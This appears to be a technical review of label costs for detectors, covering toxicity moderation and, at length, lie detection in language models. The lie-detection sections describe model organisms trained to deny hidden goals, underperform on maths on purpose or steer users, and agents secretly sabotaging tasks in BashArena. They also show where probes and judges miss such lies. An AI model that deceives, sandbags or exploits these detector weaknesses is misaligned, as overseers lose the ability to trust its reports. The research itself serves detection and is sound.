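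In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned classifier. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so it raised at most about 50 false alarms per 100,000. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its guard models, which cover a broad range of harms, blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text requests and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless replies.

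Anthropic's task is easier than toxicity detection in one respect, because ordinary conversations rarely involve anything close to chemical weapons but often include arguing, swearing and joking. Neither Anthropic study tested toxicity, so their low false-positive rates may not apply to it.

### Results on the same test sets

Majumdar and colleagues labelled a set of posts and used it to compare prompted models, guard models and Bluesky's own moderation system. The first three columns of results cover 1,000 random posts. The last column shows how many posts each detector flagged out of another 1,000, all harmless and from verified organisations.

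| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, prompted | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Gemma 4, prompted | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Llama 4, prompted | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6, prompted | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
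| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7.3% |

Llama Guard 4 is Llama 4 fine-tuned on another policy, and that training made it worse at applying Bluesky's policy, even when the prompt included that policy. Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different policies, but it flagged about a third of the random posts.

Only about 25 of the random posts were unsafe, so when a model's measured recall is 0.67, its true recall could be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.82, and the differences between the best prompted models may be due to chance. A test set full of violations would have hidden even the large differences. On another 1,000 posts, which Bluesky had already moderated and people mostly judged unsafe, the four leading prompted models all scored 0.92, but flagging every post would have scored 0.91.

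Prompted models also do much better than trained detectors when each customer brings a different policy. On one such test in *AdaGuard* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 81%, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 4% because it caught only 2% of the violations. Qwen3Guard had learned a fixed set of categories from 1.19 million training examples, and the test did not follow those categories.

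Guard models can do best when the test uses standard categories. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the same version of Qwen3Guard caught 85% of hate speech, compared with 71% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and 64% for GPT-5.2. All three caught at least 97% of the content about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so they differed far more on hate speech, whose definition people dispute. But Qwen3Guard ran in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, so some of its lead probably came with more false alarms.

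None of these comparisons includes a classifier trained on many human labels from the target platform, which is what a buyer would be paying for. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform the company's policy-reading safeguard models, but gives no figures. Its tests compare the safeguard models with other models that read a policy. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, the smaller safeguard model had an F1 of 79.9%, compared with 75.9% for the model it was built from and 81.0% for GPT-5 Thinking.

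Small score differences on ToxicChat are hard to interpret. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited the dataset and found that many apparent errors were cases where the detector was asked to judge something other than what had been labeled. For example, the request may be labeled harmful, while a detector judging the chatbot's reply correctly classifies its refusal as safe.

Two older comparisons favour human labels. In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025), a small trained network reached 73% accuracy, while the prompted GPT models reached only 61% to 64% and produced more false positives. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) tested models on comments between software developers. The best prompted models had an F1 of 0.50 to 0.56 for toxic comments, and supervised models did substantially better. The prompted models in these tests are now far behind the best available,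 so the gap may have shrunk.

### How annotator disagreement limits the score

People often disagree about toxicity, and researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of examples on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose Ann and Ben label 100 comments.

| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic |
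|---|---|---|
| Ann: toxic | 10 | 5 |
| Ann: not toxic | 5 | 80 |

If two raters agree on 90% of comments and each calls 15% toxic, they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. If each called half of the comments toxic and they still agreed on 90%, κ would be 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different shares of toxic comments are therefore not directly comparable.

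Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to missing labels. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and Dₑ is the rate expected if the same labels were shuffled among the comments. In this example it is also 0.61.

Disagreement limits how well any detector can score. Suppose that on four comments out of five, 95% of possible raters would give the same verdict, and that on the fifth only 60% would. A perfect detector would always predict the majority view. Tested against one random rater's labels, it would score

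0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

The detector would score 92% against the majority vote of three raters and 94% against the majority vote of five. The same limit applies to the supervised ceiling. If a label-free method and a supervised one both score about 92% on a test with three raters, the test cannot show which is better. Extra votes on the test examples would help, but each one adds to the cost and helps less than the one before.

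Agreement can also be high on average but very low on difficult cases. Two researchers on Majumdar's team labelled the Bluesky posts with a kappa of 0.81. But when two people judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. The same texts tend to be difficult for models and people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with one human annotator at a time and found that agreement fell sharply on texts that divided people. Much apparent model error may therefore come from ambiguity in the text or the instructions.

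Majority voting hides the disagreement in these cases. Under the rule described for Civil Comments, a comment that two of four raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all four do. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators classify posts as hateful, offensive or neither and highlight the words that led them to their choice. When two annotators disagreed on whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlighted words overlapped substantially in 73% of cases, which suggests they relied on much of the same evidence but drew the line in different places.

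The researchers compared a model trained on majority labels with two alternatives, one trained on the proportions of votes and one with a separate output for each annotator. Neither alternative was more accurate on the boundary cases, but one did become suitably uncertain about them. An operator could use that uncertainty to choose which posts to send to a person.

Voting removes individual raters' mistakes. In Civil Comments, when the labels combine all the raters' votes, a reply to a toxic comment is 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. With one rater per comment, the ratio falls to 1.63 because random mistakes obscure part of the link between the toxicity of comments and replies.

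### Bias in human labels and prompted models

Voting among annotators doesn't remove a mistake that many of them share. For example, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that annotators in widely used datasets tended to rate tweets with features of African American English as more toxic. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them its dialect, so better instructions can remove some of this bias before training begins.

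Replacing the annotators with a prompted model can introduce other biases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. All seven language models in the study had this bias.

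The bias can also distort what an operator learns about a platform. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12. Rewriting each "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise, which is good evidence that the word caused most of it. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the problem worse.

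Overall agreement with human labels would not reveal this bias. Yue and Vance prove that a detector could have a kappa of 0.9 with the crowd, flag exactly as many comments as the crowd does, and still show toxicity rising by as much as 1.65 points per level. To find the bias, an operator has to compare error rates between groups of comments, such as those with and without "you" or those in different dialects, which requires human labels for each group.

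### Unwritten rules, borderline cases and thresholds

Human labels are most useful when a community's rule is mostly unwritten. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that prompted models reached only moderate accuracy on moderation in Reddit communities and did poorly on rules specific to one community. In the study of young people's judgements, fine-tuning on their labels brought the best language model to 73% accuracy, and telling the models more about the young people and the context also helped. An operator should therefore first try writing the missing information into the policy. A prompt may be enough if the operator can spell out the rule with a definition, a list of targets and instructions for borderline cases, as in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), where GPT-5.4-mini reached a kappa of 0.72 with human labels.

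Borderline cases need experienced people, and often more than one. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions was part of a case on which moderators, human or automated, made conflicting decisions. When a bot acted first in these disputes, 95% of its actions were removals, and people usually reversed them. When one person overruled another, the person who overruled had on average 51 more days of experience as a moderator. Language models did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones. Labels from experienced moderators on disputed cases are more useful to the operator than more labels on obvious insults, which a prompted model can already recognise.

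Choosing a threshold requires human labels even when the model understands the rule. Haiku received the same definitions as the Civil Comments raters but flagged 22% of comments, while the crowd called only 7.6% toxic. At least 65% of its flags were wrong by the crowd's standard. An operator can correct the number of flags by asking the model for a score from 0 to 100 and flagging only the top 7.6%, but needs a random sample of human labels to know that 7.6% is the right share. Even then, Haiku's kappa with the crowd was only 0.31 on a 5% sample of the articles, because a threshold changes how many comments a detector flags without improving how it ranks them.

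## Detecting deception, where people cannot supply the labels directly

Most of what a moderator needs to judge a comment toxic is in its text, but the text of a reply often doesn't show whether the model is lying. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) isolated 190 replies in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and the other 112 were honest. An annotator who saw only the reply would have to give all 190 the same label and would be right at most 59% of the time, and collecting more votes per example would not raise that limit.

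Researchers therefore need other evidence of what the model believes, and each method of getting it can produce wrong labels. For a buyer, the main question is whether anyone has verified the examples used to test a detector.

### Ways of establishing what a model believes

The easiest way to get labels is to tell the model to lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use a system prompt to tell the model to answer either honestly or deceptively, and a user message to ask whether a statement is true. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and otherwise gets that statement right.

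A model that says something false may only be playing a part. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, in which it guards a secret facility and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini replied that everything was secure, but added stage directions such as "My voice is steady and firm", as if it were writing fiction. An actor who speaks false lines on stage is not lying to the audience, and it is unclear whether a detector should flag a model's false statements when it is acting in the same way.

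Instructed lies can also be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to belief. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, a classifier given only the text of the question and reply reached an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. A high score on instructed lying is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects what the model believes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues train mostly on contradictions within the conversation, which they call contextual falsehoods. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed, human annotators with the full transcript could label the statement. Labeling it a lie assumes that the model processed the evidence, which a weak model may not have done. A judge that reads the transcript can also catch these lies, so they do not show whether a detector works when the transcript contains no evidence of the lie.

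When the transcript does not show whether a model was deceptive, researchers can ask the model what it believes in a neutral setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions it always answered the same way. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and counted a switch as a departure from the model's belief.

A prompt intended to make a model lie can instead change what it believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In MASK's scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its role when they told it to stop role-playing. A hint that looks like an answer key might also change a model's belief, by persuading it that its first answer was wrong.

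A wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. In an early version of one test, the user says that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which suggests that it was not trying to deceive them.

The last option is to train a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. Its training history then supplies the label. But the label may be wrong, because a model that has learned to write "I don't know your gender" may be repeating the phrase without holding any belief that contradicts it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

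A better check is whether the hidden belief affects behaviour that the training did not cover. Some of Cooney and colleagues' organisms secretly treat the user as a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one used the feminine "je suis allée". Across many such questions, the gender organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender 78% of the time. An earlier organism that was meant to treat the user as female treated the user as male in 23% of cases.

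This verification is partly circular, because researchers can show that a model believes the opposite of what it writes only if they can already detect the lie in some setting. A model that concealed its belief in every setting would never enter the test set, so published tests may make detection look easier than it is.

### How the detectors work

An instructed-lying probe learns from pairs of texts in which the same words follow an honest instruction in one and a deceptive instruction in the other. Cooney and colleagues used a design from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They cut factual statements off five words before the end and trained a classifier on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The probe scores a new reply by averaging its scores over the reply's tokens.

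A "did you lie?" probe is applied to a model's answer to a follow-up question. To generate training data, the model names the country a famous city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then admit it, or to lie and then deny it. The developer then asks "Did you lie in the last message?" and trains the probe on the activations at the "yes" or "no". Because the model denies some of its lies, the probe cannot succeed by copying the answer.

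One lie detector needs only the model's token probabilities. After the model replies, the developer asks it a fixed set of 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the reply. Logistic regression then predicts whether the model has just lied, using the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for each question. The method works only if lying changes how the model answers other questions.

All three detectors train on constructed labels. The developer knows which instruction the model received and checks automatically that it knows the true answer.

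The remaining two detectors need no training labels. A judge reads the conversation and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge and did not show it the instructions. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and they counted a score of 8 or more as a lie.

The simpler of the two is the self-report logit, which comes from the model's own answer to "Did you respond truthfully?":

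s = log p("No") − log p("Yes").

Suppose that after an honest reply the model gives "Yes" a probability of 99.9% and "No" 0.1%, so s = −6.9. After a lie it gives "Yes" 98% and "No" 2%, so s = −3.9. The model would almost always claim to be truthful in both cases, but the lie still gets a higher score.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues compared four of these detectors on lies that came from prompts and from training. For the prompted lies, they took trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. For the trained lies, they built 13 model organisms with seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or deliberately failing mathematics questions in English. They kept only lies for which the organism's chain of thought showed the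 hidden belief. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-lying probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | – | 0.82 | – | – |

On trained lies, the instructed-lying probe has an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply 75% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is poor partly because Cooney and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, which did not suit conversations about hidden goals. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, though not enough for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

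Training only partly explains the drop. Cooney and colleagues also prompted models without that training to keep the user's gender secret. The instructed-lying probe and the unrelated-questions classifier already performed near chance on these prompted lies, so they seem to detect this kind of behaviour poorly however it arises. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that training caused its drop.

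The judge did best without any labels, but the selection of cases favoured it. Every lie in the test had visible evidence in the chain of thought, which the judge reads. Its score of 0.82 is therefore little evidence of how well it would detect lies from a model that doesn't write down its reasons. Using the chain of thought to label training data has a similar flaw. As Smith and colleagues point out, every lie the model does not spell out would get the label "honest", so a detector that catches only openly stated deception would appear to catch deception in general.

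Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in Apollo Research's original study, which had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. The released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all replies, when it should have used the average score of each reply. With the correct threshold, recall fell to 73.2%. Since the corrected threshold catches fewer lies, the original must have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of non-deceptive replies. Testing it on a few hundred new non-deceptive replies could have revealed the error without any labeled lies.

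### A probe trained on 163,016 transcripts

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same types of organism and got much better results. They trained their probes on FIBS, their collection of mostly constructed examples. It includes conversations with an added question about honesty, as well as lies that models told in games, under pressure or while imitating a disreputable assistant. The estimated label error rate of 0.74% applies to FIBS, not to the labels in the hidden-goal test.

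Their "axial" probe is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model and every token of the final exchange. The researchers first remove the organism's chain of thought, so that any mention of the hidden goal there cannot affect the probe or the logit. They then append "Did you respond truthfully?" to a denial, fill in "Yes" and then "No", and use the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

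The honest examples are the organisms' denials of goals they do not have. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given each organism's goal, judged whether a reply denied it. A separate AI monitor checked whether the chain of thought showed the goal. The researchers also trained an eighth organism, which steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. The last two columns of the table give recall at a 2% false-positive rate.

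| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Logit AUROC | Probe recall | Logit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises one company's researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Fails mathematics on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
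| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.908 | 0.913 | 40% | 39% |

At the median, the probe trained on labelled transcripts did no better than the logit, which uses only probabilities the model already provides. The two methods differed widely on individual model organisms, however, with the probe having the higher AUROC on four and the logit on the other four. An operator who did not know what a model was hiding could not tell in advance which to trust.

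The logit may work well partly because of how researchers build these organisms. Smith and colleagues observe that models trained to lie often make little effort to keep up the lie, so asking them about it works well. They expect more capable deceivers to be harder to catch this way. Training a model to insist on its honesty might weaken the logit, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train any organism against their detectors.

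The labels did help in other tests. In BashArena, agents carry out computer tasks while secretly following an instruction to do something harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps that Qwen3.5-397B took after the sabotage began, while a Claude Haiku 5.5 judge that read the agent's actions flagged 35%. The best probe also beat the self-report logit. The probe and the judge had almost equal AUROCs, 0.980 and 0.976.

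Probes also did better on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. They reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, while the logit scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the five Qwen models. But the researchers used only answers that an AI judge rated as fully truthful or extremely deceptive. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, so performance on the ambiguous majority is unknown.

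### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probe against honest answers to control questions, so that they could compare their results with those of Cooney and colleagues. The probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the earlier "did you lie?" probe. This time the chain of thought stayed in the context, and the test again used only lies where the chain of thought showed the hidden goal.

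The design of the probe explains a large part of the 0.19 gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple single-layer probes on the same FIBS data, the median was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Even at the best layer, the simple probe scored about 0.09 lower than the axial one. The other differences, including the training data, the wording of the questions and the choice of honest examples, therefore explain at most about 0.11. The researchers did not separate the effects of these differences, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from more or better labels.

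Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a threshold set on unrelated material, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. At a 2% false-positive rate, the newer probe still misses more than half of the lies on six of the eight organisms. Neither study supports relying on a probe alone to rule out a hidden goal in a model.

The two studies differ most on the model organism that fails mathematics on purpose. Its denials that it has this goal count as lies in both studies, but the axial probe caught only 5% of them, and a second way of reading the activations caught only 6%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it without context. When they asked after it had answered a mathematics question wrongly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

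That explanation may be right, but the evidence also fits a probe that misses real lies. The organism wrote in its chain of thought, "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English", which looks like an expression of belief. If we take a detector's failure as a reason to doubt the label, the test can no longer show that the detector has failed. Settling the question would require evidence of belief that does not depend on a detector.

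The Bird Labs organism is a cleaner test because the researchers designed it so that the model's belief would differ while the question and the type of answer stayed the same. The model has its hidden goal only when one line of the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, so its denial of the goal is false in that case and true when the line says the user is on the free tier. With a single threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones.

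### Seven kinds of lie

Denying a hidden goal is only one kind of lie. Liars' Bench, a test set that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. Its seven parts use different methods to establish what the model believes.

| Part | The lie | Evidence that the model believes otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Misjudges a simple statement on request | It judges the statement correctly otherwise |
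| Convincing game | Claims, for example, to be human | It describes itself differently when nobody asks it to persuade |
| Insider trading | Hides from its boss that it traded on a tip | The tip is in the conversation |
| Harm-pressure choice | Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | It chooses differently under neutral conditions |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to such a question | It has shown that it knows the answer |
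| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | Its other answers reflect the gender |
| Soft trigger | Answers falsely after certain phrases | It answers better without them |

Probes trained on one kind of lie transfer badly to others. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on instructed deception. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of it but averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and adding more labelled examples of instructed deception often made the transfer slightly worse. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports a similar result for models fine-tuned to answer "did you lie?" These models scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data and about 0.70 to 0.75 on others, and larger models often did better with only a prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that probes also often fail when a model adopts a persona with false beliefs.

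Probes seem to detect deception far better when they are trained on labels from the setting where they will be used. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested six kinds of probe on four parts of the Liars' Bench benchmark. Probes trained on other data had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48, whereas a probe trained on half of each part and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. On denials of hazardous knowledge, some of the probes trained on other data scored as low as 0.12, which means they usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A few verified examples would have revealed this reversal.

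However, some of this advantage may come from the wording of the replies. Al Zami and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama's denials of hazardous knowledge just by checking whether a reply denied knowing the answer, because most honest replies in that part of the data admit to knowing it. A probe trained on these labels could score well by recognising denials, but it would then flag every honest "I don't know" as well.

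To remove that shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues returned to the 190 identical replies. They built a detector by writing the same denial after 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They subtracted one set's average activation vector from the other's to get a direction for "knows the answer", without using any examples of the model lying. The detector scored 0.793, about the same as the 0.779 of a probe trained on instructed lies. Some random directions reached 0.733, so beating chance is not a demanding enough test here. The method also worked on Mistral, only narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies.

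To detect lies in general, Al Zami and colleagues had each model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations for the two. On Llama, this direction averaged 0.899 over five parts of the benchmark. A probe trained on instructed lies averaged 0.778, and one trained on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, labeled for belief, averaged about 0.878. The better labels therefore raised the probe's average by about 10 points, but the direction found without them scored slightly higher. On Qwen, the same method averaged 0.441, and an operator without verified lies to test it on would not have known that it was worse than guessing.

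Label-free methods also did well in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection competition. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner among detectors with access to activations used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. On the eight datasets they could test, their role-play direction averaged 0.705 and would have come 11th of 30, while a probe trained on instructed lies averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth. The two approaches ranked in the opposite order on Llama in Liars' Bench.

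### Paying people to verify test cases

Human effort is most useful here for designing and checking test cases. People can read a sample of supposed lies alongside the full instructions and remove those that look like role-play, obedience or honest mistakes. They must repeat this for each model because, as Smith and colleagues warn, a scenario that produces lies in one model may not do so in another. People can also write questions that depend on a hidden belief without mentioning it, as in the French translation example, and find honest replies with the same wording as the lies.

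Someone should also check the AI judges' labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues audited the labels that Claude Haiku 5.5 had given to individual steps of the agents' work, and asked the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 to settle 40 disputed cases from one representative sample. Opus agreed with 9 of Haiku's original labels, and with 22 of the labels Haiku gave when it could also read the agent's reasoning. These were the hardest cases, so Haiku's overall error rate is much lower. The audit used one AI model to check another, but a person with the full transcript could settle many of the same disputes independently.

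Reading thousands more denials from the same few organisms would add little. The hidden-goal test's 2,442 lies come from eight organisms built on one base model, with only 51 to 99 questions per organism. The axial probe had an AUROC above 0.8 on seven of the eight. Even if these were a random sample of all the ways a model might hide a goal, the Wilson interval for the share above 0.8 would run from 53% to 98%. Narrowing it requires more organisms with different hidden goals, built on different models, and separate evidence that each one believes what it denies.

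## Working out how many labels are enough

A buyer can estimate whether another thousand labels would help by labelling a small batch first, training detectors on growing portions of it, and seeing how fast the scores rise. A label-efficiency curve plots those scores against the number of labelled training examples.

### Drawing the curve

The developer first sets aside a random test set and uses it for every point on the curve. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes a hallucination probe trained on 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labelled answers and then on the full training set, and tested on the same 1,000 answers each time.

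The training sets should be nested, so that the set of 200 contains the set of 100, which contains the set of 50. The difference in score between one size and the next then comes from the added labels rather than from drawing two unrelated sets. With few labels, the score still depends heavily on which examples are in the set, so the developer reshuffles the labelled examples and repeats the whole sequence with several random seeds. The spread between repeats is misleading for the largest training sets. A developer with 400 labels who trains on all 400 uses the same examples in every repeat, so the spread gives little indication of how the score would change with a different 400.

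The horizontal axis should show the number of training labels on a logarithmic scale, with the same distance for every doubling, because going from 100 labels to 200 usually helps far more than going from 2,000 to 2,100. The vertical axis should show the measure that matters in operation, such as recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A label-free method's score doesn't depend on the number of training labels, so it appears as a horizontal line. The break-even label count is the number of labels at which the trained detector's curve crosses that line.

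In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) use two break-even counts because scores vary between repeats. At the lower count, the fine-tuned model is better on average. At the higher count, its average minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation, so a single training run will probably beat the prompted model. They repeated fine-tuning 100 times at each training-set size. On four tasks with yes-or-no answers, the lower count ranged from 350 to 4,250 labels and the higher count from 500 to 6,000, comparing the best fine-tuned model with the best prompted one. On four tasks with between 4 and 14 categories, the lower count was only 30 to 40 labels. Most detectors give yes-or-no answers, so the counts from the yes-or-no tasks are the better guide. The prompted models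 were also weaker than today's, and a stronger one would increase the number of labels needed to break even.

### Fitting a power law

Error often falls roughly as a power of the number of labels n:

e(n) = a + b × n^(−c).

Here a is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, b sets the size of the part that labels can remove, and c sets how fast that part shrinks. Three points determine the three constants. If the training sets have n, rn and r²n labels, with errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, then

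r^c = (e₁ − e₂) / (e₂ − e₃) and a = e₃ − (e₂ − e₃) / (r^c − 1).

Suppose a detector is wrong on 20% of test examples after training on 100 labels, 14% after 400 and 11% after 1,600. Each step multiplies the labels by r = 4. The error falls by 6 points and then by 3, so 4^c = 6/3 = 2 and c = 0.5. The remaining error is a = 11% − 3%/(2 − 1) = 8%, and b = (0.20 − 0.08) × √100 = 1.2. The curve is therefore

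e(n) = 0.08 + 1.2/√n.

If the best label-free method has an error of 12%, the break-even count is 900 labels, where 1.2/√n = 0.04. If the trained detector's error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across repeats and the label-free score does not vary, the stricter break-even count is 1,600 labels. A label-free method with an error of 7% would have no break-even count, because the trained detector's error never falls below 8%.

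Three points fit three constants exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the formula is right. With a test set of 1,000 examples, the middle error could easily have come out as 13% instead of 14%, which would have raised the estimate of a from 8% to 10.2%. Against a label-free error of 9%, the original fit gives a break-even count of 14,400 labels, while the new one implies that no number would be enough. The fit is steadier with more label counts and repeated measurements, but it is still safer for estimating how much the next doubling of labels would help than for predicting where the error levels off.

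The mistake can be large. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, trained a detector for hallucinations about images and measured AUROCs of 0.936, 0.943 and 0.944 with 50, 100 and 200 labels per class (faulty and sound). Fitting the formula to 1 − AUROC at those three points predicts that AUROC will never exceed 0.944. The detector reached 0.956 with 500 labels per class and 0.969 with about 2,400. A developer who trusted the fit and stopped at 200 would have missed most of the improvement.

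Extrapolation also fails when a detector learns suddenly. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for DeBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned on parts of HaluEval. With 2,100 labels its F1 was 0.01, meaning it caught almost nothing. With 5,300 it was 0.70. A pilot of 2,000 labels would have made labels look useless for this task. The paper concludes that about 5,000 are enough for a usable detector, but doubling the labels from there raised F1 by 0.12, and doubling them again raised it by 0.13, to 0.95. The gain per doubling had not shrunk when the data ran out.

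The probe in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* also used HaluEval, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84 with 100 labels, compared with 0.86 with the full training set. DeBERTa was scored on a different measure, but it had learned almost nothing from 21 times as many labels. A pilot therefore has to use the kind of detector the operator plans to run. If a fine-tuned model improves little as labels are added, that may be a reason to try a probe before buying more.

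Neither curve is good evidence about unprompted hallucinations. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a score based only on the wording of HaluEval's answers, with no access to any model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. Detectors trained on this dataset may be learning how its false answers are worded.

### Measured break-even counts

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) has the most useful recent curves of performance against number of labels for toxicity. It compares a fine-tuned DeBERTa with a label-free baseline, Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. DeBERTa overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 to 250 labels, but needed 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, where the task is to identify what a user is asking for. On CLINC150, another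 dataset of user requests, DeBERTa did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

The difference is probably due to how much of each rule the model can work out from the names of the options. A request to set an alarm is fairly easy to match to the words "set alarm", but the boundary between offensive and hateful posts depends on where a particular group of raters drew it. The label-free models' category shares were off by about a quarter in total on the hate-speech data, but nearly right on CLINC150. A model trained on a hundred labels can learn roughly where the raters' boundary lies.

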